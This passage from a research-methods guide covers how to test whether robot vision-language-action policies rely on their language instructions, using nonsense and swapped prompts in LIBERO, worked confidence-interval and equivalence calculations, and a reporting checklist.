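Correcting only the language-sensitive steps worked about as well as correcting every step, which is good evidence that the instruction matters much more at some steps than at others.

The analysis of failures is harder to interpret, and it doesn't show that later stages of a task depend less on language. In 53 of 100 failed episodes with translated instructions, the robot first went irrecoverably wrong while moving to the target, and in 18 it did so while grasping. But most tasks start with moving to a target, and a robot that goes to the wrong place has no chance to fail at a later stage.

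A more direct test would start with the original instruction and replace it at a defined event, such as when the gripper closes on an object. In simulation, experimenters can save the state at that point and continue from it with each replacement text and with the original instruction. In LIBERO Goal, a robot holding the bowl could take it to several destinations, so it should still need its instruction. A robot holding the cream cheese has only one trained destination, so gibberish might have little effect.

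Changing the prompt during an episode may not affect the robot's behavior immediately. LIBERO runs at 20 actions per second, so a policy that carries out fifty planned actions before replanning can follow its old plan for up to 2.5 seconds. Experimenters should allow for that delay before concluding that the robot ignored the new text.

### Recording what the agent did

Experimenters should record whether the robot completes the original task, any other tasks it completes, the first object it approaches and grasps, and whether it moves at all. If the agent can reply, they should record its questions and refusals separately from unfinished tasks.

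Xie and Alanwar ended each episode at the first completed task, so they would have missed any case in which the robot did the usual task first and then the requested one. Letting episodes run to the time limit and logging every completed task in order avoids this problem.

In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) show how separate measures can change the interpretation of a failure. They trained SmolVLA to grasp a named object, one of five on a table, and recorded how often the robot was holding that object at the end, how often it grasped anything, and how often its hand finished within 5 cm of the named object.

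| Where objects could appear | Grasped the named object | Grasped anything | Finished near the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Regions of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on the table | 2% | 12% | 4% |

They conclude that the policy can still reach and grasp but increasingly fails to choose the instructed object. But for the larger regions, the hand always finished near the right object, so most failures there were probably missed grasps. Their explanation fits the last row better, although the robot rarely grasped anything there either.

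### Interpreting nonsense and swap results together

The next table shows which conclusion each combination of results supports, assuming that the policy succeeds with its original instruction and has the skill to do the swapped task.

| Original-task success under nonsense | After a valid swap, it does the requested task | After a valid swap, it does the original task | After a valid swap, it does neither |
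|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high | It follows instructions it can read and otherwise does the scene's usual task | It ignores text in this scene | The text affects it, but the new request disrupts it more than nonsense does |
| Falls sharply | It uses the instruction to choose a task, though it may only recognise familiar sentences | Strange text disrupts it, but a valid request doesn't redirect it | The cause is unclear, because any change of text might disrupt it |

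If success falls under nonsense, the result with the neutral suffix helps to show whether missing information or unfamiliar text was the cause.

Many policies won't fit into one cell. In Xie and Alanwar's swaps in LIBERO Object, for example, π0.5's episodes were split among all three outcomes. For such policies, it is better to report the share of each outcome than to choose one label.

### How many episodes to run

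Suppose that experimenters run n independent episodes in each of two conditions and observe success rates p₁ and p₂. The 95% interval on the difference extends on either side by about

1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

With 100 episodes per condition and success near 80% in both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate between real and nonsense prompts is about ±11 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.0016 + 0.0016)). Narrowing the interval to ±5 points takes about 490 episodes per condition.

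Matched episodes can reduce that number considerably. Suppose that a robot runs from the same 100 starting states with its original instruction and with nonsense, with these results:

| | Succeeds with nonsense | Fails with nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with the original | 74 | 6 |
| Fails with the original | 4 | 16 |

The success rates are 80% and 78%. The difference comes entirely from the ten starting states where the outcomes differ. If b = 6 is the number where only the original succeeds and c = 4 the number where only nonsense does, the standard error of the difference is

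√[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n = √(10 − 0.04) / 100,

or 3.2 points. The 95% interval on the change is therefore −2 ± 6.2 points, compared with about ±11 for independent episodes. At this rate of disagreement, about 150 starting states would be enough for ±5.

Matching starting states helps only if a state tends to produce the same outcome in both runs. If the outcomes were unrelated, they would differ in about 33 of the 100 states, and the interval would again be about ±11. Using the same random noise in both runs may make the outcomes agree more often.

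The interval in this example runs from about −8 to +4 points. It includes zero but also a drop of eight points, so it doesn't show that success was unchanged. To support that claim, experimenters should choose an equivalence margin, the largest change they would consider negligible, before seeing the results. At the usual 5% level, they can call two rates equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. Here that interval runs from −7.2 to +3.2, which passes with a margin of ±10 points and fails with ±5.

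The choice of margin can matter a lot. Ide and colleagues checked whether further training had changed π0.5's score on the standard starting states. The 90% interval lay within ±10 points in 15 of 21 cases, but within ±5 points in only seven.

Experimenters often don't need to show equivalence. To show that a robot didn't need its instruction, they only have to rule out a large drop in performance. For the humanoid given a prompt about the weather, the 90% interval on the change runs from about −2 to +16 points. This fails a ±10-point equivalence test but makes a large drop very unlikely.

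All these calculations assume that the starting states provide independent evidence, which is often doubtful with nonsense prompts. A policy that defaults to one task in LIBERO Goal might succeed in all 50 episodes of that task and none of the other 450. The usual interval for 50 successes in 500 is about 8–13%, which doesn't show that success depended entirely on the task. Reporting results for each task makes this clear.

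A bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at random to see how much the result varies, can account for such grouping. Ide and colleagues redraw starting states and keep all the runs from each state together. Generalising to new tasks would require redrawing whole tasks, and with only ten tasks the confidence interval will usually be wide. If a policy uses no random noise, repeated blank runs from one starting state should count as a single observation.

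### Reporting checklist

A report of a nonsense-prompt control should include:

- every replacement string exactly as the model received it, with any template, the token count and any truncation
- how the researchers chose and screened the strings, and whether blank or similar text occurred in training
- the model version and how the researchers selected it
- the scenes and starting states, and the tasks possible in each scene
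- the time limit, the number of actions per second, and how many actions the policy carries out between observations
- the step or event at which the text changed
- the number of episodes for each task, string and condition, including failed or missing runs
- success with the original instruction and after a valid swap, alongside the nonsense results
- every task completed, whether or not anyone requested it, with results for each task as well as the average
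- how often the agent did nothing, moved without completing a task, asked a question or refused
- which episodes share a starting state or random noise
- an interval on each difference, the unit that the researchers resampled, and the equivalence margin behind any claim that behaviour was unchanged
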